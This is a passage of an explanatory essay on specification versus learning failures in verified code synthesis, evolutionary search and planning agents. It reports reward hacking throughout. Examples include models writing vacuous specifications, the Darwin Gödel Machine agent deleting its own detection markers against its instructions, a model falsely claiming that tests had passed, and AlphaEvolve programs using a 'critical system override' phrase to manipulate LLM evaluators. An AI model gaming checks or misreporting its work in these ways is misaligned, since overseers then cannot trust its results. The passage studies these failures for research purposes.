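With a logical specification and an exact verifier, only the condition about domain assumptions is in doubt. It can still matter, because a proof about a program relies on assumptions about the machine that runs it. Alur and colleagues give the example of a program that averages two numbers by computing (x + y)/2, which is correct for ordinary whole numbers. But a computer that stores numbers in 32 bits can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295. If x and y are both 3 billion, their sum is too large,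 so the computer keeps only the last 32 bits and the program returns 852,516,352.

If the specification treats x and y as ordinary whole numbers, an exact verifier will accept the program (x + y)/2. The program meets the specification, and the specification describes an average correctly, but the assumption that the machine can hold the sum is false. Alur and colleagues instead specify the inputs as 32-bit numbers, which makes the size limit part of the specification. The verifier can then reject (x + y)/2, and the synthesiser has to find a program that avoids the overflow.

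## What happens when a language model writes the specification, the code and the proof?

A synthesiser with an exact verifier cannot return a program that breaks its specification, but somebody still has to write the specification. Language models can now write the specification, the program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A separate tool checks the proof. If it finds a gap, the model can read the error message and try again, much as a synthesiser does with a counterexample.

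Researchers mostly use a few such tools. Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier, Verus checks Rust programs, and Lean is a proof assistant that mathematicians also use. In Dafny and Verus, the author writes the precondition after the keyword "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures", adds hints such as loop invariants, and leaves the rest to an automatic solver. In Lean, the author usually has to write more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

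It doesn't matter much if the model is unreliable at writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects the wrong ones. But if the model also wrote the specification, a valid proof is no evidence that the specification matches what the user wanted.

### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use the word *vericoding* for generating verified code from a formal specification, though some later papers include writing the specification. They collected 12,504 specifications (3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean), of which 10,868 remained after quality checks. Language models had produced many of the specifications by translating them from another formal language or from ordinary English. Nine models then had to write the code and the proof, usually with five attempts per task.

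| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The Lean figures leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. The researchers also blocked the obvious ways to cheat, such as telling the verifier to assume something false or replacing the postcondition with "true".

Bursuc and colleagues then inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9 percent of the specifications behind these successes were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. They write that these are still "perfectly valid vericoding tasks, just different tasks than originally intended".

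This is a fair description of what the models did, but it changes what the success rates mean. The 82 percent is the share of Dafny specifications that some model met, not the share of intended programs that some model wrote. If this small sample is representative, roughly a quarter of the successes across the three languages are proofs about the wrong task. By the definitions used here, these are specification failures, and a better model would produce more of them.

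Proofs have since become much easier to get. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. The best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.51 percent of them, but with one attempt each it wrote an acceptable proof for only 13.82 percent. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that the whole benchmark had been translated into Lean and that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

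The two results aren't directly comparable, because the October agents could check and revise each proof up to 40 times. But the same model also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs when given up to ten attempts under the benchmark's own Verus rules. In both cases it worked from specifications that experts had already reviewed. Serbanuta and colleagues do not yet know how well their results carry over to specifications written from scratch.

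### Three levels of checking

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single percentage of "verified" programs mixes up three properties:

1. *Acceptance*: the verifier accepts the proof.
2. *Binding*: at least one postcondition refers to a function or condition defined in the separate specification file.
3. *Fidelity*: the specification captures what the user asked for.

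They illustrate the differences with a program that should return the largest number in a list. In one version, the specification file defines the maximum correctly, but the program has no postcondition, so the proof doesn't show that the program meets that definition. This version passes the first check and fails the second. In another version, the postcondition does refer to the definition, but the definition accepts any number that isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 then passes the first two checks and fails the third.

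Vempaty and colleagues tested how often the first two checks disagree by having Claude Opus 4.7 write ten Dafny programs for each of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval. They copied the method and the example prompt from an earlier system. The verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1 percent.

| Accepted samples with | Share |
|---|---|
| No postcondition | 94.7% |
| A postcondition that does not refer to the specification file | 3.4% |
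| A postcondition that refers to the specification file | 1.9% |

On two other sets of problems, the last figure was 2.7 and 2.3 percent.

Most of the programs worked, with 92.6 percent of the samples passing HumanEval's ordinary tests, but the proofs didn't show this. A plausible reason is that the example in the prompt has no postcondition, only a list of expected results. Dafny assumes these results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. A model that copies this pattern gets a proof that its program is well formed and terminates, but no proof that its answers are right. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people summarise such results, not the earlier system. They tested only one model with one style of prompt, so other systems may do much better.

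They also warn that a missing reference does not prove that a specification is empty. The postcondition "the result is twice x" fixes the answer completely, but it fails the second check because it doesn't use anything from the specification file. A condition that is always true passes the check if it has a name in that file. The 1.9 percent therefore measures the form of the proofs, not their worth. The 94.7 percent is stronger evidence, because a proof without any postcondition cannot establish a general fact about the program's answers.

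The second experiment used the team's own system, which counts a program as fully verified only if every component passes the first two checks. The system writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Rust. On a Rust version of MBPP, 124 of 1,080 fully verified samples (11.48 percent) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82 percent) failed. These failures could have come from a weak specification or from a mistake in the translation, the surrounding code or the tests.

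The researchers also tested the specifications of the 1,316 LeetCode samples that had a proof and passed the hidden tests, checking preconditions and postconditions separately. Only 535 passed. Some of the failures may be harmless, since a precondition can differ from the reference without affecting the program. But a correct program with a valid proof can still have a poor specification.

Under the two-way split, a program that fails the first check because it breaks its postcondition is a learning failure, while the third check is for specification failures. A failure of the second check is harder to classify, because somebody may have written a good specification that the proof ignores. But if the postcondition the developers actually used to select the program was empty, this is a specification failure too, even if the right condition is written in another file.

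### How to test a specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is correct. This is the problem of validation again. However, if we know the right answers for some inputs, we can test a specification much as we would test a program. It should accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones. (Researchers call these properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which.)

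*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) shows four ways to get a specification wrong. Its example is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list and returns −1 if the number isn't there.

| Mistake | Example | What the verifier then does |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | The list may not contain repeated numbers | Can accept a program that goes wrong on repeats |
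| Precondition too loose | The list need not be sorted | Rejects a binary search that is right for sorted lists |
| Postcondition too strict | The answer may not be −1 | Rejects every program |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position of the number will do | Can accept a program that finds a later position |

The first and last mistakes are the dangerous ones because they let a wrong program through. The other two get in the way of correct programs, so people are more likely to notice them.

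Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into ordinary code and ran it on test cases from programming competitions, including inputs that competitors devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 percent of 581 problems, while the other leading models did so for 51.1 to 57.8 percent. The models' specifications often failed on problems for which the models could write correct code. A language model used as the judge missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught.

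Xie and colleagues used a similar method on their own benchmark. They ran its postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that were too loose, even though expert review was already part of the benchmark's construction. One of the 60 was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, and it accepted −9 and −8 as an answer.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that tests a specification before the model writes any code. For each example, the system checks that the precondition accepts the input and that the postcondition accepts the right output. Then it tries random outputs and small changes to the right one, looking for a wrong output that the postcondition also accepts.

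In one of their examples, a program must decide whether a list was sorted and then rotated. A faulty postcondition requires that *if* the result is true, the list has this property. The right answer for the list 1, 2, 3 is "true", but the search finds that the postcondition also accepts "false", because it requires nothing when the result is false. A program that always returns "false" would therefore pass. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the problem.

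Feng and colleagues report that their specifications matched the intended meaning for 97.4 percent of the problems in VERINA, a Lean benchmark. This figure depends partly on their own judgement, because an automatic prover showed that 150 of the 188 specifications were equivalent to the benchmark's reference, and they inspected the rest by hand. In 16 cases they concluded that the reference was wrong. They also found problems in 18 of the 161 specifications in CLEVER, a second Lean benchmark. The random tests took only nine minutes on a laptop to find 13 of the VERINA defects.

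But the search for wrong outputs relies on each input having only one right answer. The tests also missed three specifications that were too strict, because the examples happened to satisfy the extra conditions. The model had written those examples itself, and a model that misreads a request may make the same mistake in its tests.

Some researchers use proofs instead of running the specification, but then a failure is harder to interpret. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models prove that a specification accepts each correct output. The best model's specifications passed the full evaluation for only 28.05 percent of the HumanEval problems. Even with specifications written by human experts, however, the best model completed all the proofs for correct outputs in only 30.49 percent of cases. The low score may therefore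 reflect the models' weakness at proving more than flaws in their specifications.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (*VerusEval*, October 2026) compared several tests on 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted with model-written specifications. Only 42.3 percent passed all three checks, which looked for trivial conditions, ran test cases, and compared the specification logically with a reference. The test cases rejected 23.6 percent. Among the specifications that passed every available test case, the researchers could prove only 63.2 percent equivalent to the reference.

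Verus accepted one specification for a program that should return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required the returned list to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the program to return [9]. Not all the other failures are real errors, because a failed proof of equivalence doesn't show that two specifications differ.

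The reference specifications can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious ones and found apparent defects in 36. One described the minimum of a list without requiring the minimum to be in the list. After they repaired it, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that the benchmark had marked wrong for disagreeing with it turned out to be equivalent to the repaired version.

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in Java. Of the specifications that a verifier accepted, 22.7 percent had no postcondition. Only 35.6 percent held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. When the researchers gave coding agents separate scores for the precondition and the postcondition, the agents wrote better specifications, measured on tests they had not seen.

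### Whose failure is a weak specification?

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The model writes the postcondition "the result is not negative", a program that always returns 0, and a valid proof that the program satisfies the postcondition. This looks like a specification failure, because the program meets its specification. But it also looks like a learning failure, because the user's request was fine and the model turned it into a bad specification.

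Both diagnoses are right, because they compare different things.

| What we are judging | The objective | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The program | The postcondition | Specification failure |
| The model's whole answer | The user's request | Learning failure |
| The model | A training reward for passing the verifier | Specification failure |
| The model | A training reward that also tests the specification on wrong outputs | Learning failure, if the tests expose the mistake |

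*Re:Form* (2025) reports a real example of the third row. Researchers trained a model to write Dafny specifications and rewarded it when they passed the verifier. The model began to write weak specifications that passed trivially. It had learned to do what was rewarded, so the fault was in the reward. The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as precise as a reference.

*SpecRL* (2026) describes training with a reward based on tests, with no reward for empty specifications. Otherwise an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt whose proof fails, and the model might learn to prefer empty ones. If a model trained this way still writes a specification as weak as "the result is not negative", the fault lies in what the model learned if the tests detect the weakness, and in the reward again if they miss it.

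Models can also exploit weak specifications when they write only the program. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny code and rewarded them when the verifier accepted it. The success rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Tan then filtered out the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work after feedback. On the filtered benchmark, success rose from 9.7 to 31.1 percent. Because the tasks and the training both changed, these figures don't show how much of the first improvement came from exploitation.

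The puzzle is simpler to describe in terms of refinement. In the example, the program refines the specification, but the specification does not refine the request, so the fault is in the step from the request to the specification, whatever we call it.

This works as long as the request is definite enough. "Return the largest number" is definite enough, but Lahiri gives an example that isn't, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that repeats, giving 1, 3, 4. A specification for either result is a reasonable reading of the request, so we can't call one a failure until we know what the user meant. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder that, like some synthesisers, asks the user about inputs on which its candidate programs disagree. In a small study with 15 developers, using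 TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent.

A further problem is that a model that writes everything can make its own task easier by choosing a weak specification, which is usually easier to prove, much as a coding agent might alter its tests. It can also change the program. In the Java study, 5.6 percent of the accepted specifications came with altered code, although the task was only to describe the original. The first of the four conditions requires an objective that is independent of the training examples, and here the objective must also be independent of the solution.

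Developers can enforce this by settling the specification first. Feng and colleagues test it before the model writes any code. Serbanuta and colleagues reject a proof if the agent has changed even one character of the theorem it was supposed to prove.

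## Does the split hold for evolutionary methods?

Evolutionary methods usually rely on something weaker than a proof checker, a program that gives each candidate a score, and a candidate can score well by exploiting mistakes in that program. The search keeps a population of candidates, such as programs or robot bodies, and repeats three steps:

1. *Variation*: make new candidates by changing or combining old ones.
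2. *Evaluation*: run each new candidate and score the result.
3. *Selection*: choose parents for the next round, favouring those with high scores.

Engineers call the scoring rule a *fitness function*. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares it to a horse breeder's decision about which animals to mate. The fitness function is a written objective in the same sense as the reward in CoinRun, because someone chose it and anyone can run it on a new candidate.

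Natural selection has no fitness function in this sense. Animals that leave more descendants become more common, but nobody chose reproduction as the goal. Some computer experiments work the same way, with programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. We can call reproductive success the "objective" of such a process, but only as a description. Natural selection can't have a specification failure because nobody wrote an objective for it.

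### Three surprises from digital evolution

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over, which was fast enough to score well. This is a specification failure like the one in the boat race. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before its movement began to count.

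Another case from Lehman and colleagues is closer to the coin example. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating after each poisonous item and abstaining after each edible one. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem without changing the scoring rule, so the fault was in what the networks had learned from an accidental pattern.

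In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that would bring an aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. The fitness function favoured low mechanical stress. Some candidates braked so hard that the force was too large for the simulator to store, and it recorded zero instead. These candidates received perfect scores for landings that would have been disastrous.

The rule "keep the stress low" was sound, and these candidates were terrible by that rule. What was false was the domain assumption that the simulator calculates forces correctly, which is like an assumption about how far the lift travels after its motor stops. But the simulator also computes the score, so anyone who counts it as part of the written objective will call the same case a specification failure.

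### Patches that pass the tests

The best-studied engineering use of evolution is automated program repair, and its best-known tool is GenProg. A user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. GenProg makes patches by deleting code or copying code from elsewhere in the same program, concentrating on the parts that run during the failing tests. A patch's fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes. The search stops when a patch passes all of them or time runs out.

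Lehman and colleagues describe a faulty sorting program whose tests checked that its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all the other candidates received full marks.

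Early evaluations of GenProg reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found that GenProg had fixed far fewer.

| Out of 105 bugs | GenProg |
|---|---|
| Reported as fixed | 55 |
| With a patch that gives the right output on every test input | 18 |
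| With a correct patch | 2 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from mistakes in the tests. Some tests checked only that the program ended with an exit code of 0, the usual signal for success, and not its output. The written objective was weaker than the researchers thought, so these are specification failures.

The other 16 bugs had patches that passed properly checked tests and were still wrong. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. Deleting a feature that few tests cover is an easy way to get rid of its bug. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that can only delete functionality, and it did slightly better than GenProg, with passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3. Some of the tasks were hardly fair to a repair tool, since 36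 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to what the software did.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the tests, added new ones that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those bugs. It produced no patches. One possible reason is that no combination of GenProg's edits could repair them. A later tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but only 3 of those patches were also in GenProg's space. Another possible reason is that the search had no intermediate scores to guide it. Most of the programs initially failed only one test, so a patch either scored no better than the original or passed every test. Either way, with the better objective GenProg returned no patch instead of a wrong one, much as a synthesiser with an exact verifier returns nothing when its language is too small to express a correct program.

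### Is a test suite a specification or a sample?

The 16 wrong patches passed every test. If the tests are the specification, the specification was incomplete. If they are a small sample of the inputs the program should handle, GenProg generalised badly from them.

Smith, Barr and colleagues took the second view in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also published in 2015, and used terms from machine learning. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two separate sets of tests. The instructor wrote one set from the assignment's requirements, and a tool generated most of the other from a correct solution. Smith and colleagues gave one set to the repair tools as training data and kept the other as held-out data.

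The patches overfitted, often breaking behaviour that the training tests barely covered. Patches were better when the tests exercised more of the program, and when the tests were the instructor's rather than generated. Both results fit the idea that a test suite is a sample and that a larger or better-chosen sample helps. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. But the students were beginners and their programs were about 13 to 24 lines long, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional programmers.

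Treating tests as a sample makes sense here because the requirements and the correct solution give the right answer for any input. A lot of older software has neither. Smith and colleagues found that, in March 2014, only 43 of 4,685 Python-related packages in the Debian collection depended on the most popular Python library for writing contracts, which state what code must do. If the tests are the only statement of what a program should do, the task is again programming by example, and there is nothing to compare the tests with.

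Even when a fuller standard exists, tests can fail in two ways. They can accept a wrong output, as the sorting tests accepted the empty list. A million more tests of the same kind would also have accepted it, so the rule itself needs to change, for instance by requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input. This is a specification failure. Tests can also leave out an input. If a patched sorting program goes wrong on negative numbers and no test contains one, the rule is sound, and one test with negative numbers would expose the fault. This is better described as a learning failure from too small a sample.

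Adding tests does not reliably solve the problem in practice. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes adding automatically generated tests for 224 bugs. The extra tests could change which patch a tool produced, but they were not effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. A generated input is also of little use without a known correct output, and the faulty program is not a reliable source for that output.

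### When a language model makes the changes

GenProg could only delete or copy existing code. In AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025), a language model reads some of the better programs and writes new versions of them. The user normally supplies the evaluator, which is fixed code that runs and scores each program.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited loopholes in the evaluator instead of finding genuine solutions.

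Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator tests it only at whole numbers. The function x² − x passes because it is 0 or more at every whole number, but at x = 0.5 it is −0.25. To catch this, the evaluator would have to test points between whole numbers.

One of their experiments tests the difference between a bad specification and a small sample especially well. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. For n = 36, an easy arrangement uses 70 tiles and the best uses 45. Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for a program that works for every n, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares, such as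 36 and 49. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for perfect squares, but the one the researchers tested on other sizes gave inconsistent results.

The evaluation left out sizes that aren't perfect squares, much as CoinRun's training levels never had a coin in the middle. Testing more perfect squares would not have exposed the problem. The scoring rule was not at fault, since it counts tiles and penalises invalid arrangements, which works just as well for n = 37. This is a learning failure if the prompt is the objective. If the objective is instead the average score that the evaluator computed, the programs met it and the researchers chose the wrong sizes. Georgiev and colleagues explain the result in the second way, noting that the setup never rewarded performance on other sizes.

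Evaluators that used language models were easier to exploit. In one guessing game, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to ask simple questions of a cheap model that knew it. The model was instructed never to reveal the function completely. Eventually, the best programs worded their questions so that the model mentioned the function in its answer, and they competed on how quickly they could do this. The researchers then allowed only yes-or-no answers.

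Another experiment used a logic puzzle with three guards, three doors and prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third answers truthfully only about one of the doors. AlphaEvolve soon found a pair of questions that guarantees $110 if the guards follow their rules. But cheap language models played the guards and made mistakes on the complicated questions, so the strategy earned only $83 on average. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs earned the full $110 by telling the guards that a "critical system override" required them to answer truthfully.

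In CoinRun, both solutions earned the same reward in training, but this evaluator gave the wrong solution a higher score, so a better search would only have found it sooner. The score as written didn't match the puzzle because it relied on the false assumption that the guards follow their rules.

Where possible, the mathematicians replaced a loose check with a rigorous one. For a problem about the largest sofa that can pass through a corridor with two turns, they verified which points of the sofa stayed inside the corridor throughout. For a problem about Kakeya sets of points, the evaluator could score a construction only on particular prime numbers. Two other AI systems then produced a proof covering infinitely many primes and translated it into Lean. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets a general requirement that an AI method for mathematical discovery have either a proof that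 a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies the result.

### When the candidate can edit the measurement

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. The language model inside each agent stays fixed, while the agent's tools and way of working change. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks parents from it, has each parent write a modified version of itself, and tests the new agent on coding problems. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, had risen from 20 to 50 percent.

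The best agent from the SWE-bench run also did better on Polyglot, a benchmark the run did not use. It solved 28.9 percent of the problems, while the original agent solved 14.2 percent, so the improvement was not just overfitting to SWE-bench.

In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from falsely reporting tool use. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had run none. To detect this, they had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The highest possible score was 2.

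One agent reached 2 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector had nothing to find. Another agent reached 1.67 without doing this. Zhang and colleagues call the trick *objective hacking* and found that it was more frequent when agents could see the checking functions.

The first agent's perfect score implies that the objective was wrong, but the agent also broke a rule in its written instructions. Its behavior also fits Ngo's separate category of reward tampering, because it changed part of the apparatus that measured it, as did the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files. An evaluation is not independent if the candidate controls the evidence it relies on, so developers have to keep that evidence out of the candidate's reach before they can use the score to classify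 anything.

Later systems have changed how the search chooses parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution with a measure for a whole *clade* (an ancestor and all its descendants). A better rule for choosing parents, however, does not by itself protect the measurements from the agents.

### Birth control and the perfect optimiser

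Alignment researchers often use human evolution as an analogy for training an AI system. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans now use birth control. John Wentworth argues in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that birth control is an outer failure (a wrong objective), though it might look like an inner one (a wrong learned solution). He counts masturbation as an inner failure.

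The difference is what was available in the ancestral environment. Birth control pills didn't exist, so a desire for them didn't reduce fitness, and even a perfectly optimised human might have had it. The problem arose because the environment changed. Masturbation was available all along and presumably wasted a little effort, so Wentworth thinks a human fully optimised for that environment probably wouldn't do it. On this view, it persists because the optimisation was incomplete. One reader doubted the biology and suggested several ways masturbation might improve health or fertility. If any of these is right, the example fails, but the general argument doesn't depend on it.

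That argument defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward over the training distribution. If training produces a policy that behaves badly in use, and no other policy scores higher in training, the objective gives its highest score to a bad policy, which is an outer failure. If another policy scores higher, the optimiser failed to find it. A fully successful optimiser therefore leaves only outer failures. Deception counts as one of these, because a policy that behaves perfectly until training ends has the highest possible training score.

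Evan Hubinger replied that his definition of outer alignment takes the expectation over all data, including the data the system will encounter in deployment. A deceptive policy must misbehave somewhere, so it loses reward there and isn't optimal. Hubinger's definition is similar to davidad's score for everything a policy would do.

| Case | Outer failure, counting training data only? | Outer failure, counting all data? |
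|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles for points | yes | yes |
| Agent that runs past the coin | yes | no |
| Policy that behaves well only in training | yes | no |

Both arguments are valid, because "optimal" means something different in each. For a reward written in code, either expectation makes sense, and we can choose the more useful one. For natural selection, nobody can say whether the objective was reproduction in the ancestral environment or reproduction anywhere, so how we label birth control depends entirely on how we describe evolution.

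Richard Ngo objected that Wentworth's version would make practically every problem an outer failure, since training never includes everything that happens later. Another reader gave an extreme example in which every training input has a 0 added to it and every input in use has a 1. A policy that behaves well only when it sees a 0 can still be optimal in training, so no objective passes. Wentworth answered that training doesn't have to match the world exactly, but that the whole procedure, including the design of the system, must cope with the changes that matter.

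Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria that has the same structure as deception, though no planning was involved. Ofria wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. Whether they broke the rule depends on whether we count all their behaviour or only their behaviour in the test.

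Ofria then changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but some programs still passed because they only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performs them half the time has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one test, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent ones. Matching the distribution was not enough with so small a sample. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed offenders as they ran.

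Hubinger's definition assumes unlimited data, which would rule out this kind of luck. Wentworth pointed out that unlimited data still leaves open how often each case occurs. Suppose 60 percent of patients with a certain scan result have cancer in the training hospitals, but only 30 percent do where doctors later use the system. If the system has to answer yes or no, the most accurate answer is "yes" in training and "no" in use, and more scans from the training hospitals will never reveal this. Hubinger had argued that frequency doesn't matter in supervised learning because perfect performance means getting every case right, but that is impossible if the same scan can have either label. For reinforcement learning, he proposed using the environment that the system will actually encounter, which does determine the frequencies.

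Wentworth later accepted that Hubinger and Ngo defined outer alignment to exclude generalisation errors. He restated his conclusion with three conditions instead of two: a system is aligned if its objective is sound, it makes no generalisation error, and the optimiser fully succeeds. GenProg had trouble with all three. Some tests did not check the output, others left out inputs on which the patches were wrong, and with better tests the search found nothing. The third condition also assumes that a solution exists. For some bugs, GenProg's search space contained no correct patch, so even a perfect optimiser would not have helped.

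## Does the split hold for agents that search or plan?

GenProg searches for a patch once, and people can inspect the result before they use it. A planner searches again every time it acts. It uses a model of the world to predict where each action would lead, then takes the action whose predicted results score best on an explicit objective. The planner therefore still uses its objective when it acts, unlike the CoinRun agent, which uses its reward only during training.

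### A planner with no learned parts

In the simplest planners, people write the objective, the model and the search procedure by hand. The rule is to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

E_M[U | a]

Here U is a score for outcomes, M is a model that gives the probability of each outcome, and E_M is the average score weighted by those probabilities. The search procedure computes and compares these averages.

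Suppose a planner picks routes for a delivery van, and the company wants parcels to arrive as soon as possible. The ring road is 25 km long and takes 30 minutes. The route over the bridge is 10 km long and takes 20 minutes. If the bridge is closed, the van has to turn back and use the ring road, driving 33 km in 60 minutes in total. The bridge is closed half the time, so this route takes 40 minutes on average, and the van should use the ring road.

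| What is wrong | Bridge | Ring road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | ring road |
| The objective is distance, not time | 21.5 km | 25 km | bridge |
| The model has the bridge closed only 10 percent of the time | 24 minutes | 30 minutes | bridge |
| The search stops after checking the case where the bridge is open | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | bridge |

The van makes the same bad choice in the last three rows. Using distance is a specification failure, and the wrong closure rate is a false domain assumption, like the one about how far the lift travels after its motor stops. The unfinished search is an ordinary programming defect, because the program doesn't carry out its own rule. None of these is a learning failure, because the planner didn't learn anything. Using that term for every departure from the written objective would group the wrong closure rate with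 the unfinished search, though they need different repairs.

Because the parts are separate, we can test them one at a time. If the van switches to the ring road when we let the search finish, the search was at fault. But this test can fail when two parts are wrong. Suppose the planner uses the wrong closure rate of 10 percent and also checks only the case where the bridge is open. Correcting the rate alone leaves its estimate for the bridge at 20 minutes, and finishing the search alone raises it only to 24. The van takes the ring road only after both repairs, so there is no single root cause.

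### When training supplies the parts

For most real tasks, nobody can write an accurate model by hand. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent called PlaNet that plans with three learned parts. One estimates the current state from the agent's observations, one predicts the next state, and one predicts the reward. At each step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states they lead to, adds up the predicted rewards and refines the sequences.

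Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. Many planners therefore look only H steps ahead and use a learned *value function* to estimate the reward that will come afterwards. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, score a sequence of actions by its expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V(s_H)

The rewards r₀, r₁ and so on come from the first H steps, and V(s_H) is the estimated value of the state the plan reaches. γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The planner takes the first action of the best sequence it finds and then plans again.

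Errors in the learned model build up because each prediction starts from the previous one. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) shows that if each reward is between 0 and 1 and the model's error at each step is at most ε, the predicted total reward over H steps can be wrong by up to εH(H−1)/2. This is 10ε for five steps and 45ε for ten.

Errors in the value function matter less when the planner looks further ahead. Sikchi and colleagues prove that an H-step planner falls short of the best possible expected reward by at most

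2/(1 − γ^H) × (C + ε_p/2 + γ^H·ε_v)

The term C comes from errors in the model, ε_p is the loss from failing to find the best plan, and ε_v is the largest error in the value function. If γ is 0.9, value errors can lower the return of a ten-step planner by about 1.1ε_v and that of a policy that looks one step ahead by 18ε_v. Planning ahead is therefore useful when the value function is worse than the model, a conclusion that *Look Before Leap* (2025) also reaches.

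The formula adds up the three kinds of error, so we can't tell from the total shortfall which of them caused it. The formula also has no term for a wrong objective, because it measures the shortfall in the written reward. A planner that perfectly maximises a bad reward therefore has a shortfall of zero.

Ngo and colleagues point out that if a planner's learned reward model is systematically biased, a better model of the world can make matters worse, because more accurate predictions help the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently.

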